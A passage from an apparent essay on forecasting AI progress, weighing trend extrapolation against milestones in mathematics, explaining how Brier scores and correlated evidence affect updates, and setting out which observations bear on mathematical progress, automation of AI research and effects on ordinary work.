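| LEAP experts and superforecasters (medians): about 20% chance of a Millennium problem by 2030 | 2025 | Two proofs by November 2026 |

Todd had given a Millennium problem a 7% chance of being solved by December 2027 and calls this forecast "woefully off." Todd's mistake was to expect a wide gap between FrontierMath problems, which are hard but have known answers, and problems that need a new insight. Models solved nearly all the FrontierMath problems and then some famous problems that needed a new insight, all within about the same year.

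Two bets from 2025 also look nearly settled, with about four years left. Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, at $100,000 or less each. The quasi-Riemann proof seems to meet the mathematical part of that standard. Michael Druggan bet that by the end of 2030, Litt would say AI had produced interesting mathematical research. In May 2026, Litt said so of the unit distance result.

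The blog post *Forward looking* predicted more precisely that, by the end of 2026, AI would both write and check research-level proofs better than the median mathematician. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten First Proof problems in a day. Few mathematicians could do that with problems from outside their own fields, so the prediction about writing proofs looks right. Nobody has made a similar comparison between models and mathematicians for checking proofs.

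The successful forecasts in the table deserve some suspicion. *2025 in AI predictions* points out that people who publish bold predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI, and it found that most predictions for 2025 were too optimistic. Someone who predicts a breakthrough every year will be right in the year it comes. McLau and Hassabis expected much the same thing, but one forecast failed and the other succeeded because of a difference of about nine months.

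The wording of a question can matter as much as the mathematics. LEAP counts a Millennium problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does, which takes at least two years from publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, noticed this and gave only a 2% chance for 2027. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)², with an outcome of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

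The answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no, so Mayland will score a nearly perfect 0.0004, even though AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026. For 2030, Mayland gave 40%. If the institute accepts one of the proofs by then, he will score 0.36 and the panel's median will score 0.64. If acceptance takes seven years from publication, as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, the answer will be no and the panel's median will score 0.04, a good score for a forecast that badly misjudged the mathematics.

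### Where each method did better

Extending trends worked best for benchmark scores about a year ahead. The 2025 survey was most accurate on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and its worst benchmark forecast was for a benchmark where many respondents had not extended the trend. Over longer periods, the choice of trend mattered more than the method. The post-2024 trend gave much better forecasts than the trend from 2019, but in early 2025 nobody could be sure it would last.

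Forecasters had no trend to extend for open problems, because AI had not yet solved any. Most milestone forecasts gave dates that were far too late, because people judged a problem by how hard it was for mathematicians. It would have been better to extend the trend on mathematics benchmarks and assume that open problems were a fairly small step beyond them. That assumption was a guess at the time, but it is easier to defend now.

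Looking at milestones worked better in two other cases. Greenblatt learned from whole programs written by AI that models could do far more on easily checked work than METR's chart suggested. Cotra's wedding showed that rapidly rising scores had not yet produced an agent that can spend months dealing with caterers and guests. Neither approach predicted revenue well. Assuming a constant growth rate gave forecasts that were too low for 2025, and superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, a level the two companies had passed by July.

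### What each kind of evidence is good for

The case for trends is that we can check both where they were right and where they were wrong. Record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to the trend line for almost two years, so forecasters know how large an error to expect. Disappointing models stay in the data, and predictions based on a trend can turn out wrong.

A trend becomes less useful when its measure stops being informative, and Cotra doubts that time horizons mean much beyond a few weeks. Longer projects usually break down into shorter ones, just as a school test with a hundred questions is really a hundred half-minute tasks. An agent that could reliably do two-week tasks might therefore manage a year-long project. One of Cotra's colleagues has therefore proposed measuring difficulty by the time a large team would need.

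Cotra's possible exception is a mathematician who works on one conjecture for a year before finding a workable approach. Open problems may therefore still measure progress when software tasks no longer do. They have no maximum score, because there is always a harder problem. Once someone has ruled out an older solution, a model also can't have memorized the answer. Unlike a benchmark score, which matters only for what it predicts, a solution is valuable in itself.

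But companies choose which results to announce, so a forecaster should give more weight to success rates on a fixed list of problems, such as Thomas Bloom's 68 conjectures.

### The dispute over general intelligence

People on LessWrong have long argued about what can be inferred about general intelligence from success in mathematics. Sceptics say that many problems in some areas of mathematics can be solved by working through symbols and combining known methods, so a model that learns to work in such an area can solve them without becoming much better at anything else. They also object to treating mathematical research as a single ability. They compare it to programming, which includes both adjusting the buttons on a website and inventing an algorithm, though success at the first is little evidence of ability at the second. They consider proving something new weaker evidence of general intelligence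 than introducing a concept that mathematicians find worth using.

Others have answered with examples, including early solutions to Erdős problems and an inequality about curves that AI helped people both find and prove. The sceptics can reply that these cases don't show models creating concepts. Hassabis set a similar standard in 2025. He wanted AI to come up with a new Riemann hypothesis, not just prove the existing one, and thought this was three to five years away.

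The results of 2026 mostly fit the sceptics' account. The quasi-Riemann proof, for instance, introduced no new concepts. Results on METR's judgement tasks also fit this account. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Greenblatt thinks that taste and judgement have improved substantially more slowly than general skill as an agent.

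In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he doubted language models could produce ideas near the limits of human knowledge until they solved important open problems. He also reports that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters by July 2026, and that they held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting tournament in August.

No program can confirm a forecaster's probability when the forecast is made. Greenblatt separates tasks that a model can check as it works, tasks that only its trainers can check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Forecasting belongs in the second group, since past questions have known answers. Models have therefore become good at a task that automated search can't do. But forecasting eventually gives clear feedback, so success at it doesn't show that models will be good at work with no agreed measure of success.

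The sceptics' narrowest claim, that models succeed only where they can search and check, therefore looks wrong. Their wider point still holds, because nobody has shown that the ability to prove theorems carries over to work that is hard to check even in training. If mathematicians began to build on concepts that came from a model, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics.

### Why ten solutions are not ten observations

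Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a run of solved problems should change a forecaster's mind. Here it compares two explanations, that ability grew steadily and passed a threshold, or that growth sped up:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if growth sped up ÷ chance of the evidence if growth was steady)

All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds, and one new model then solves ten problems from a fixed list within a year. The forecaster thinks that each problem had a 10% chance of falling under steady growth and a 20% chance under accelerating growth. Treating the ten solutions as independent doubles the odds ten times:

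2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, or a 99.9% chance that growth sped up

This is badly wrong, because the ten solutions have a common cause. Suppose the problems need about the same level of ability, so that a model above that level solves nearly all of them and a model below it solves almost none. The real question is then how likely such a model was to appear that year. If the chance was 30% under steady growth and 60% under accelerating growth, the evidence doubles the odds once:

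0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that growth sped up

After the first few solutions, further ones add almost no evidence for one explanation over the other, because a model that could solve those few would probably have solved the rest under either. Problems on real lists vary in difficulty, though, so extra solutions do give some information about how strong the model is. Results from a second company would also add some evidence, but less than an independent observation would, because the companies use similar methods and react to each other's successes.

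The evidence is weaker still if companies began to spend far more on mathematics that year, because a run of solutions would then have been more likely even without faster growth. If the extra spending raised the chance of such a run under steady growth from 30% to 50%, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.2, and the chance that growth sped up would be only 55%.

An index score can be more informative than all ten solutions. Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record was 164 to 174, and the actual score was 174. Suppose steady growth predicted a bell curve centred on 169 with that 90% range, and accelerating growth predicted one of the same width centred on 173. A score of 174 is then 3.7 times as likely under accelerating growth, which would raise the probability of accelerating growth from 50% to 79%.

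Multiplying this by the ratio of 2 from the solved problems, to get 88%, counts a model's ability twice if that model produced both the score and the solutions. Under the threshold model, once a forecaster knows how capable an AI model is, the problems it solved provide no further evidence about how fast ability grew. Solved problems add the most evidence when the company has not released the model and no index score exists, as with the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs.

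### Three questions that need different weights

The same evidence can be strong for one forecast and nearly useless for another. The next table gives illustrative ratios of the kind used above. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change the forecast.

| Evidence | Much faster progress in next year's mathematics | Automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | Large effects on ordinary work by then |
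|---|---|---|---|
| A run of solved open problems | 5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Index scores above the trend | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| An outside estimate that a company's models improve twice as fast | 1.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Revenue and workplace use above expectations | 1 | 1.2 | 4 |

A forecaster who had given each outcome a 30% chance would raise the first to 68%, the second to 39% and the third only to 32% after the run of solved problems. The exact ratios are debatable, but applying the same ratio to all three outcomes is a mistake.

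**Next year's mathematics.** Success rates on fixed lists of open problems should count most. GPT-6 Astra solved two of Bloom's 68 conjectures (3%) with one attempt at each. If success on open problems rises as steeply with index score as it does on FrontierMath Tier 4, and models gain another 14 index points in a year, the rate on similar problems should rise to about 54%. A rate near that on the 51 conjectures still open at the end of October would support forecasts of many more solutions. A rate of 10% would suggest that the remaining problems vary much more in difficulty than those in Tier 4, or that the rush of results in autumn 2026 depended heavily on extra effort. Less famous lists, such as the one for computational geometry, are also worth watching.

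Solved problems deserve much less weight as evidence about the automation of AI research. Greenblatt notes that research at AI companies usually needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about which ideas to try, whereas a proof is easy to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. METR's report on Anthropic is evidence on the other side. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

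Several observations in 2027 would help decide between these views. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected AI to succeed more often than not by early 2027 at tasks that take a company's research engineer a full day. OpenAI's agents recently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so success on most day-long tasks by spring would be a good reason to expect automation sooner. So would a second outside assessment that found the doubled pace at another company, or a decision by METR's staff to use an evaluation that a model had designed. If Anthropic's pace falls back towards its earlier rate, the doubling was probably a temporary catch-up. In the AI Futures Project's simplest extrapolation, AI replaces human researchers between July and September 2027, so that forecast can soon be clearly tested.

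Neither solved problems nor benchmark trends have been a good guide to AI's effects on ordinary work. Patel has observed that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but useful only as fast as pessimists predict. Revenue is the main exception, since it has outpaced almost every forecast. But companies can spend heavily on AI long before it changes employment or economic output. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on either by now.

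Direct measures of use should therefore count most. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% that most people had expected, and forecasts 12% by 2027. A share well above 12% would justify expecting larger effects, especially if it also rose outside software. Agents that organize a complicated event from start to finish would also justify this, as would faster growth in the time horizons that companies measure on their own work, which Naam found to be short. If revenue growth slowed to two- or threefold a year while models kept solving famous problems, forecasters should raise their expectations for AI in mathematics but lower them for office work.
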